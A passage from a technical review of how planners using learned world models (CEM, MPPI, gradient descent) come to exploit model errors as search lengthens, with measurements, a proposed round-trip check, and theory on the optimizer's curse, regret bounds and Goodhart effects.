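This is the share of the problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. Tian and colleagues measured the rate in thirteen settings.

| Adversarial rate | Task | Planner | World model | Problems lost, of those solved at some iteration |
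|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 |
| 52% | Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 |
| 47% | Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 |
| 32% | Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 |
| 17% | Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 |
| 16% | Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 |
| 14% | Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 |
| 8% | Push-T | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 |
| 7% | Two-Room | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 |
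| 7% | Two-Room | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 |
| 6% | Push-T | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 |
| 0% | Push-T | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 |
| 0% | PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 |

In about half of the settings, the longer search did little or no harm. The two rates of zero each come from 50 or fewer solved problems, so the true rates could be as high as about 6%.

The rate counts losses without subtracting later gains. On Cube, CEM lost 25 problems, but its best single iteration solved only about nine more than its final one. A borderline plan can also alternate between success and failure as CEM makes small changes to it, which raises the rate even if the model is not misleading the search. A high rate therefore needs to be read alongside the success curve, which clearly falls on Wall.

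Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the final failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier working one. These are therefore model failures, but the lower predicted cost is little evidence of how badly the plans failed, since CEM lowers it over a search anyway.

*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) shows the same pattern in one scene with two versions of a model. With the first version, the planner chose a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 after four updates, and the task succeeded. After eight or twelve updates, it chose one with a predicted cost of 10.3, and the task failed. With the second version, the task still succeeded after eight updates but failed after twelve. The cause could be the predictor, the cost function, or later decisions in the episode, and single cases like these aren't enough to identify it.

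### Why the model can't flag the bad plans

If failing plans were unusual under the model, a planner could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling failing plans from working ones (0.5 is chance).

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
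| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the model's prediction, and the planner has already optimized that prediction to look like a success. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

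The last two scores measure the actions instead. They do slightly better on Wall, where failing plans contain unusually large actions. One remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range of the training data, which on Wall raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%.

It didn't help elsewhere. On Two-Room, it cut the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also cut success from 77% to 70%. A planner can thus have a near-zero adversarial rate because it solves fewer problems. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%. The planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

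### Mislabelled positions in the Wall data

Much of the damage on Wall comes from an error in the training data. The dot moves two units for each unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored position labels. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal.

Suppose a plan's actions add up to 10 units in one direction. The dot moves 20 units in the simulator, but the model predicts that it moves only 10. CEM can therefore lower the predicted cost with actions that are too large, and the dot ends up in the wrong place.

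After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and fine-tuned the model on them, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Extra training doesn't explain the improvement. On a set of 50 problems, the success rate was 42% after fine-tuning on the original labels and 84% after fine-tuning on the corrected labels.

The steep decline on Wall is thus mainly evidence of what a long search does with one systematic error, and weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a typical world model. The error can't explain the losses on Cube or Reacher, which use a different model and different data. A lower validation loss also doesn't guarantee a lower adversarial rate. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some normalization statistics in the Two-Room model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to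 10%.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't require anyone to find the error first. They train a small second network on recorded data to estimate which actions led from one latent state to the next. The planner applies this network to the states the world model predicts for a candidate plan, and compares the estimated actions with the planned ones. If the plan contains a large push but the predicted states show only a small movement, the estimated actions will differ from the planned ones.

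Each predicted state covers five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. On Two-Room, it explained 96% of the variance in these sums, while a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

Let $r(a)$ be the average squared mismatch for plan $a$. With $\hat c(a)$ for predicted cost, the planner minimizes

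$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad \lambda = \beta\,\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch across the candidates in the current iteration. Their ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can work even if the mismatch doesn't identify bad plans reliably, as long as the mismatch is larger for the bad plan than for the good one by enough to outweigh the bad plan's lower predicted cost.

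On Wall, this "round-trip check" raised the final plan's success from 39% to 76% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, a standard defence in this field, reached 61% success. On Cube, the check raised success from 64% to 79%. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, it raised success from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues report the overhead.

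The check helped in all seven settings with an adversarial rate of at least 14%, though only five of the gains were significant. Success fell in five of the other six settings, including a drop from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T. A penalty that steers the search away from the model's errors can also steer it away from good plans, so it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate first, which Tian and colleagues suggest doing on about 50 problems.

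### Gradient descent on AntMaze

Gradient descent can exploit a model more directly because it follows the slope of the model's predictions. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CriticJEPA*, using a three-level world model called H-JEPA on AntMaze. The upper levels choose subgoals, which are latent states for the robot to reach next, and the bottom level chooses the robot's actions. The planner starts from random action sequences and improves them with up to 90 steps of AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent.

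At 720 points in the robot's episodes, Liu and colleagues held the subgoal fixed, stopped the planner after different numbers of steps, and executed the next 10 actions (5 at the shortest planning horizon). They then measured the squared latent distance between the state the robot reached and the subgoal.

| Gradient steps | Executed error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

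Almost all of the real improvement came in the first ten steps, but the predicted error kept falling throughout. Over the full 90 steps, the predicted error fell by about 10 while the executed error fell by only 1.9, and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the gradient. A plan's predicted cost $\hat C$ is its realized cost $C$ minus its optimism $\epsilon$, so the direction in which gradient descent moves is

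$$-\nabla \hat C = -\nabla C + \nabla \epsilon$$

The first term improves the plan. The second makes the model more wrong about it.

An example shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a plan is a single number $a$, its realized cost is $2 + (a-1)^2$, and the model underestimates that cost by $a^2/2$.

| Plan | Realized cost | Predicted cost | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
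| $a = 1$ | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $a = 2$ | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Starting from $a = 0$, descent first lowers both costs. The realized cost reaches its minimum at $a = 1$, but the second term keeps pushing $a$ higher. Descent stops at $a = 2$, where the two terms cancel and the realized cost has returned to its starting value.

An error that is the same for every plan has no gradient, so it doesn't affect gradient descent, just as it doesn't affect a planner that compares plans. But a small error can still change sharply between similar plans. Such an error may point gradient descent in the wrong direction even if it doesn't change the ranking of a few very different plans.

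### Ranking recorded plans and optimized plans

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking directly by executing, at each of 300 states, eight action sequences recorded from similar states and eight found by separate gradient searches.

| Plans | Rank correlation of predicted and executed error | Model picks the best of eight | Executed error of the model's pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
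| Recorded | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Optimized | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

A random choice would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores don't help choose among the optimized plans. Part of the drop may occur because all eight searches minimized the same score. Their results probably differ less in predicted error than recorded plans do, which gives the model smaller differences to rank them by.

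The optimized plans still led to better results than the recorded sequences. The recorded sequences began in similar states but weren't aimed at the current subgoal, so even when the model ranked them well, its top choice tended to end farther from the subgoal.

CEM has a similar effect on the model's ranking. Zhang and Li ran a small five-round search with JEPA-WM and executed 64 plans from the first round and 64 from the last. Picking the top-scored plan in each set achieved the following fractions of the value attainable within that set.

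| Task | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Push-T | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Wall | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.06 |

The plans in the last round are usually better overall, so this doesn't mean the search made them worse. The search has already discarded the bad plans that score poorly, and the score is less useful for choosing among those that remain.

Success over whole episodes can also peak early in the search. When Liu and colleagues started gradient descent from the suggestions of a trained network, two steps raised AntMaze success from 84.0% to 94.7%. Ten steps gave 91.3% and twenty gave 90.7%. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the gain from the first two steps is clear, but the later decline could be chance.

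### A gradient-based planner that was no more optimistic

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) found no such difference between gradient-based search and sampling. Successive convexification makes a linear approximation of the world model around the current plan. It solves the simplified problem to find a better plan nearby, checks that plan in the full model and repeats, up to 40 times. Younger compared it with CEM and MPPI on two tasks in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Hitting a hazard ends the episode.

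Optimism here is the return the model predicted for a plan minus the return the robot received. With 10-step plans, it ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 across planners, and successive convexification without a sampled starting plan had the lowest value. With 30-step plans, it ranged from 2.41 to 2.56, and successive convexification started from a small MPPI search didn't differ significantly from the samplers.

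Several differences from the AntMaze study could explain this.

- **A shared overestimate.** The planner adds a learned estimate of the rewards that come after the plan ends. Younger trained this estimate towards the better outcomes in the data, so some optimism is expected for every planner.
- **Smoother networks.** Younger used smooth activation functions and, in most of the models, limited how quickly the networks' outputs can change. This could keep the second term of the gradient small. But the 10-step results combine models with and without the limit, so they don't show whether it matters.
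- **Short steps.** A penalty keeps each new plan close to the previous one. Its purpose is to keep the straight-line approximation accurate, but it may also stop the search from moving far into regions where the world model is wrong.
- **Smaller plans.** The robot has two controls, so a 10-step plan has 20 numbers. The plans in Boney and colleagues' experiments had 25 numbers on Cartpole, where they saw no problem, and 180 on Half-cheetah, where they did. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a Wall plan has only 50.

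The measurement also differs. Younger's planners replan at every step, so the return the robot receives includes later corrections, whereas Tian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues executed each plan without revising it. Younger also left out the last 299 steps of every episode, because too little of the return can be observed from those steps. When the planners kept a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, about two thirds of the collisions happened in the first 300 steps. Most episodes that ended in a collision therefore contributed little or nothing to the comparison, although an overrated plan would have done the most damage in those episodes.

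Equal optimism also doesn't show that a longer search is harmless. Younger ran the samplers on 20-step plans with 512 sequences per round and again with 95,040. The average return fell from 2.07 to about 1.69 for MPPI, and from 2.58 to about 1.41 for CEM. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, so this result is tentative.

### Why other studies found search failures on Wall

The decline on Wall seems to contradict the earlier evidence that most failures there come from too little search, although the studies differed in search length, trained models, and amount of replanning. Yin and colleagues cut DINO-WM's failures on Wall from 13 to 2 by changing only the search, and Jia and colleagues labelled 19 of 25 failures as search failures.

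| Study | DINO-WM model from | Iterations per search | Plans per episode | Success on Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Original release | 10 | 1 | 54% |
| Tian and colleagues | Original release | 10 | 2 | 88% |
| Yin and colleagues | Original release | 10 | Up to 3 | 91% |
| Tian and colleagues | Original release | 30 | 1 | 39% |
| Zhang and Li | JEPA-WMs release | 30 | 1 | 65% |
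| Zhang and Li | JEPA-WMs release | 30 | Replans throughout | 73% |

The official Wall search stops after 10 iterations, just before the peak that Tian and colleagues found. At that point, CEM has had little time to replace good plans with overrated ones, and many of its failures are on problems it hasn't solved yet, which a better sampler can fix. Replanning then repairs most of the remaining failures, so an evaluation that reports only the final success rate doesn't show the decline.

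With the DINO-WM model from the JEPA-WMs release, which Jia and colleagues also used, Zhang and Li raised the success rate of a single plan from 16% to 65% by going from 5 rounds of 64 candidates to 30 rounds of 300. They didn't execute the plans from intermediate rounds, so success could have peaked somewhere in between. But 65% after 30 rounds is far above the 39% for the original release, so a long search probably reduces success less with this model.

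Whether a failure comes from scoring or search also depends on the definitions used. If CEM solves a problem at iteration 11 but no longer solves it at iteration 30, the earlier plan can be used as the known solution in Jia and colleagues' test. The final plan has a lower predicted cost, so this counts as a scoring failure in the test. Under Yin and colleagues' definition, the same failure can count as search error, even though the remedy is to search less, because a planner that stops at iteration 11 uses the same model and no extra rollouts. Stopping there would cut the failures from 90 to about 65 of 148, so at least 28% of the failures after 30 iterations are search error by their definition.

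### The three metrics along one search

On Wall, whether the planner appears to be optimizing harder after iteration 11 depends on the metric. Model bits keep rising, because the predicted cost falls and fewer random plans can match it. The divergence between CEM's current and initial distributions generally rises too, because the distribution keeps narrowing. Metrics based on realized value fall instead.

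| Metric | Iteration 11 | Iteration 30 | Iteration 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real bits (rough) | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Regret against a planner that always succeeds | 44 points | 61 points | 72 points |
| Regret against the same planner stopped at iteration 11 | 0 points | 17 points | 28 points |
| Fraction of attainable value | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The fraction assumes that random plans almost never succeed and that the oracle always does. A failure counts as 0 real bits and a success as 12.2, the rough estimate from Zhang and Li's random plans on other Wall problems. The direction doesn't depend on that estimate.

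Regret is misleading if the evaluator assumes that more search makes a better oracle. When the oracle runs the same CEM search for 60 iterations, the plan at iteration 11 has a regret of −28 points, which means it does better than the oracle's plan.

On AntMaze, the change is milder. If the oracle is the best of the four tested stopping points, regret in latent error is 2.5 at the start, 0.2 after 10 steps, 0 after 30 and 0.6 after 90. With the starting plans as the base, the fraction of attainable value at those points is 0, 0.92, 1 and 0.76. The last 60 of the planner's 90 gradient steps lose about a quarter of what the first 30 gained.

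## How much selection survives model error

In several of the experiments above, a planner's model bits kept rising while its realized results stalled or fell. Part of that gap would appear even if the world model had no systematic bias.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans all have a true value of zero, and the model's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. The overestimate grows with the number of plans.

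| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 300 | 2.88 |
| 9,000 | 3.83 |

The overestimate shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in *The Optimizer's Curse* for three options with evenly spaced true values. When adjacent values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chosen option is still overestimated by 0.54 on average (originally reported as 0.22), and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07.

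### The r-squared rule

How much real selection remains depends on how well the model's scores track reality. Suppose predicted and realized value are jointly normal under the base distribution, with correlation $r$, and measure both in standard deviations from their base averages. A plan with a predicted value of $z$ then has an average realized value of $rz$. The share of a normal distribution above $z$ falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so for large $z$

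$$\text{model bits} \approx \frac{z^2}{2\ln 2}, \qquad \text{real bits} \approx \frac{(rz)^2}{2\ln 2} = r^2 \times \text{model bits}$$

If the error is independent of realized value, $r^2$ is also the share of the variance in predicted value that comes from differences in realized value between plans. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned reward, interprets the same formula to mean that optimization power is divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

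The r-squared rule is inaccurate at the budgets planners use. On average, the best of 9,000 random plans has 14.0 model bits and a model score 3.83 standard deviations above the mean. With $r = 0.4$, its average realized value is 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. About 6.3% of random plans do at least that well, which corresponds to 4.0 bits. Realized values vary between searches, and those above the average add more bits than those below it lose, so the average is 4.5 real bits. The r-squared rule gives $0.16 \times 14.0 = 2.2$ bits.

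| Correlation $r$ | $r^2$ × model bits | Average real bits, best of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The approximation fails near the middle of the distribution, where it gives the median plan zero bits instead of one. It is more accurate for the gain from extra search. Going from 300 plans to 9,000 adds 4.9 model bits and, at $r = 0.4$, about 1.0 real bit. That is a conversion rate of 0.20, compared with the rule's 0.16.

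If the oracle picks the plan with the highest realized value among the same 9,000, it gains an average of 3.83 standard deviations over the base, and the planner gains an average of $0.4 \times 3.83$. The fraction of attainable value is therefore exactly $r$, or 0.4, and regret is 2.3 standard deviations.

An evaluator has to measure the correlation $r$ on plans drawn from the base. Predictions vary less among the top tenth of plans by predicted value, so a correlation of 0.8 over the whole base falls to 0.48 within that group, even though the errors are no larger.

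If the errors are independent of value, shrinking every prediction towards the base average by the factor $r^2$ removes the optimism. It doesn't change which plan ranks first, though, so regret stays the same. Shrinkage improves the choice only if it is stronger for plans whose scores are less reliable.

If values are jointly normal and $r$ is positive, a longer random search always helps on average. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell under strong optimization, as success did on Wall, so the errors in those cases must have some other form.

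### A regret bound for a fixed set of candidates

Jia and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need realized values to be normal. Let plan $i$ have realized cost $C_i$ and predicted cost $\hat C_i = C_i + e_i$, and let the planner choose the lowest predicted cost among $N$ candidates. They assume that:

- each error $e_i$ averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda e_i}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$);
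- the errors are independent of the realized costs, though not necessarily of each other;
- the candidate set is fixed independently of the errors.

The planner's expected regret against the best of the $N$ candidates is then at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

The proof is short. Let $i$ be the chosen plan and $j$ the one with the lowest realized cost. The planner preferred $i$, so $C_i + e_i \le C_j + e_j$, and therefore

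$$C_i - C_j \le e_j - e_i \le \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k$$

It remains to bound the largest error. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k e_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \max_k e_k}\right] \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda e_k}\right] \le N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_k e_k] \le \ln N/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The same argument applies to $-\min_k e_k$, and adding the two inequalities gives the bound.

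The factor of 2 is unnecessary under these assumptions. Realized costs alone determine which plan is $j$, so its expected error is zero and only the chosen plan's error needs a bound. Expected regret is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

Comparing $N$ random plans provides about $b = \log_2 N$ bits of selection, so the tighter bound is $1.18\,\sigma\sqrt{b}$, or $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000 plans. Squaring the number of plans doubles the bits but raises the bound by only 41%. However, if plan values are normally distributed, the gain available from searching them grows at about the same rate, so the bound is informative only if $\sigma$ is smaller than the real spread between plans.

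An error that all candidates share doesn't count towards $\sigma$. On demonstration excerpts from Meta-World, about half of the squared error was shared. The part that varied between excerpts had a median size of 0.86 times the spread of their realized costs. Independent errors of that size would leave a correlation of about 0.75 between predicted and realized cost, but the median rank correlation was 0.53. These errors probably depend on how good the plan is, which breaks the second assumption.

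### More candidates from the same source

To vary only the number of candidates, Jia and colleagues drew random subsets of plans they had already executed and had the model choose one plan from each. The fraction below uses a random candidate as its baseline and, as its upper limit, an oracle that picks a working plan whenever the subset has one.

| Task (DINO-WM) | Candidates | Random candidate works | Model's choice works | At least one works | Fraction |
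|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 5 | 35% | 65% | 67% | 0.9 |
| Push-T | 900 | 35% | 69% | 73% | 0.9 |
| Meta-World | 5 | 45% | 54% | 77% | 0.3 |
| Meta-World | 30 | 45% | 50% | 95% | 0.1 |
| RoboCasa | 5 | 56% | 53% | 80% | −0.1 |
| RoboCasa | 30 | 56% | 52% | 88% | −0.1 |

The Push-T candidates came from CEM, but Jia and colleagues retrieved the others from demonstrations without using the model, so those sets meet the third assumption. On Meta-World, regret in latent cost rose from 0.07 with two candidates to 0.30 with thirty, somewhat more than the 3.6-fold increase that normally distributed errors would produce.

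The drop from 54% to 50% is small enough to be chance, but the tasks differ a lot. In the third of Meta-World tasks where the model ranked the excerpts worst, success fell from 42% with five candidates to 32% with thirty, while in the best third it rose from 61% to 63%. Jia and colleagues sorted the tasks using the same excerpts, so the sorting itself produces some of the difference between the thirds.

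### Why CEM escapes the bound

CEM draws its first 300 plans before scoring any, so the bound covers them. It draws all later samples where earlier predicted costs were low, and those costs were low partly because of the model's errors. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their result as a hypothesis about CEM, not a guarantee.

The excess can be large. Suppose every plan has the same realized cost, and the model's error is a linear function of the plan's 50 coordinates with equal weights, scaled to have standard deviation $\sigma$ under a standard normal base. The most overrated of 3,000 plans drawn from that base is overrated by about $3.5\sigma$, within the limit of $4.0\sigma$. CEM with 300 samples, 30 elites and 10 iterations also uses 3,000 rollouts, but it moves its mean in the same direction at every iteration and ends at a plan overrated by roughly $16\sigma$. A real model's error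 wouldn't keep growing linearly, but the example shows that the number of rollouts doesn't limit how overrated an adaptive search's final plan can be.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that covers adaptive choices, such as an analyst looking through a dataset and reporting its most striking result. Applied to planning, the bound limits average optimism to at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the chosen plan and the model's errors. A plan chosen without looking at the scores has $I = 0$. If all $N$ plans are equally good and their errors are independent, picking the best-scoring one has $I = \ln N$, which gives the earlier limit. Under the same assumptions, picking at random from the best 90 of 9,000, as a quantilizer might, has $I = \ln 100$, which lowers the limit from $4.3\sigma$ for the single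 best plan to $3.0\sigma$.

For CEM, $I$ can far exceed $\ln 9{,}000$, because the search isn't confined to 9,000 plans fixed in advance. Estimating $I$ would require retraining the world model many times on fresh data and checking how much the chosen plan varies, so the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a measurement.

### One overrated plan in ten thousand

A high correlation doesn't rule out a few very large errors. Suppose realized values are standard normal and the model predicts them perfectly, except that a bug adds 10 to the predicted value of one plan in 10,000. The correlation between predicted and realized value is 0.995, so under the r-squared rule, 99% of model bits would survive.

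| Random plans compared | Model bits | Average real bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| 9,000 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| 100,000 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 7.5 |

Small searches rarely include a plan affected by the bug. With 9,000 plans, the planner picks an affected one 59% of the time, and with 100,000 it almost always does. Real bits recover at a million plans because the bug raises the scores of all affected plans equally, so the model still ranks those plans correctly relative to each other. If there were always a rarer bug with a larger effect, real bits might never recover.

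### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.) They write predicted value as true value $V$ plus an error $X$, and ask what happens to $V$ as selection for the sum becomes stronger. They show that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

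under four conditions:

- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is independent of $V$.
- $X$ is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it.
- $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail: for some $p > 1$, the ratio $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero.

Model bits then grow without limit while the average realized value returns to that of a random plan. The average realized value instead grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and $V$ has no upper limit. This result again assumes independence.

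The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which led to the paper, explains the difference with a sum. Suppose value $V$ and error $X$ add up to 8. With normal tails, the density falls as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so two contributions of 4 lower the log density by $8 + 8 = 16$ nats, while a single contribution of 8 lowers it by 32. The most likely high-scoring plans are therefore partly good and partly overrated. With tails that fall as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, two contributions of 4 lower the log density by $2 + 2 = 4$ nats, and a single contribution of 8 lowers it by 2.8. A high score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and if errors have the heavier tail, it comes almost entirely from error.

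Limiting divergence from the base doesn't always help. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if predicted values are heavy-tailed under the base, some distribution of plans reaches any chosen average predicted value with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t$ above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in $10^{12}$ plans. A planner that picks such plans once in a thousand raises its average predicted value by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, at a divergence of 0.03 bits. Its realized value barely changes. The theorem shows that such planners exist, but it doesn't show that a given search will become one.

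### Replies and later results

One commenter on the blog post objected to the word "catastrophic", because the limit is only as bad as not optimizing at all. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that random behaviour can itself be very bad. Random behaviour by a robot arm near people probably would be very bad.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. In the example above, the planner makes the extreme plans a billion times more likely, which adds up to 0.03 bits of ordinary divergence but about 20 bits of Rényi divergence of order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score, provided the chance of a score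 above $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to constants, for some $\theta > 0$. The average score of the best of $n$ samples then grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. The theorem limits only predicted value, so it rules out runaway scores but doesn't show that any real gain survives. It also doesn't cover the power-law errors in the example, whose tails are too heavy.

A planner that minimizes latent distance can't satisfy Kwa and colleagues' conditions exactly either. Predicted cost is never below zero, so the model can't underestimate a plan's cost by more than the plan's realized cost. But the ten-thousandth-plan example only requires a group of bad plans to score better than the good ones, which can happen even when errors are limited.

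Critics attacked the independence assumption most. One commenter expected the proxy to be accurate in familiar situations and unrelated to value elsewhere, which independent noise can't represent. Kwa and colleagues give their own example in which dependence matters. Let $V$ be standard normal. Plans with $V$ between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the model scores all others perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of $V$, yet strong selection brings no gain. About one plan in 800 is mediocre but scores above 6 because of error, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6. Selection would work if every plan had the same size of error, so making the model more accurate on the best plans has made the planner worse.

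Dependence can also push results below the base average, which independent errors can't do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases in which optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true goal's.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, including those for 16,000 responses from a chat model. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and true reward explains the falling true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their tests don't cover world models, whose errors could be distributed differently.

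### Average error and error where the planner looks

Researchers usually judge a world model by its average error on test data, which can be tiny even if the model badly overrates the plans that the planner chooses. In the ten-thousandth-plan example, the average error is 0.001 over random plans but 5.9 over the plans that a 9,000-plan search chooses, almost 6,000 times larger. Random shooting can multiply the average size of the error by at most $N$, so to guarantee an average error of at most 1 in the chosen plan, the average over random plans would have to be at most 1/9,000. Ordinary testing would probably miss the bug, because 1,000 random test plans have a 90% chance of including no affected plan.

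Errors can also be easy to miss because they fall in only a few steps of a rollout. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, studied world models that predict the screen in 26 Atari games. They ran each model for 60 steps, replaced some of its predicted frames with real ones, and measured how much closer this brought the predicted return to the true return. Steps where the player earned a reward or the episode ended, plus the steps adjacent to them, made up a median of 16% of a rollout.

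| Steps replaced with real frames | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Rewards and endings | 70% |
| Same number, at random | 17% |
| Same number, largest pixel error | 15% |

The model's pixel error was about the same on the important steps as on the others (the median ratio was 0.85). A small mistake, such as a ball that just misses the paddle, hardly affects the pixels but changes the return. Replacing the important steps also improved how the models ranked plans. Lowering average pixel error might therefore do little for a planner.

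The amount of training data may limit useful selection as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. The responses' true values are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the average real gain is at most

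$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the term equals 12.6 bits, and a larger divergence budget doesn't raise the limit. In experiments with a large model as the judge, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in real gain. The 12.6-bit figure doesn't transfer to world models, which are useful because they generalize to action sequences outside the data. Such generalization would be impossible if the values were independent.

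### Correcting each metric

Bits need executed samples. For random shooting, an evaluator can exploit the fact that the search depends only on ranks. Let $u$ again be the share of base plans that score at least as well as a given plan, and let $E(u)$ be the average realized value of plans at that rank. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V(a^*)] = \int_0^1 E(u)\, N(1-u)^{N-1}\, du$$

*Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates a curve of this kind for language models from answers of known quality, and uses it to predict when taking the best of more samples will start to make the chosen answer worse. Replacing $E(u)$ with the average real bits at each rank gives the planner's real bits.

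For $N = 9{,}000$, 63% of the weight falls on the top 1/9,000 of plans, and 1,000 randomly chosen plans would probably include none of these. Scoring a plan takes much less effort than executing it, so an evaluator could score 900,000 random plans in the model, as many as 100 searches would score, and execute the roughly 100 that fall in that top band. The evaluator also needs to execute a separate set of random plans to convert realized values to bits, and 1,000 of them can resolve about 10 bits. The formula doesn't apply to CEM or gradient descent, so the evaluator has to execute their final plans from many searches and compare those with the random set.

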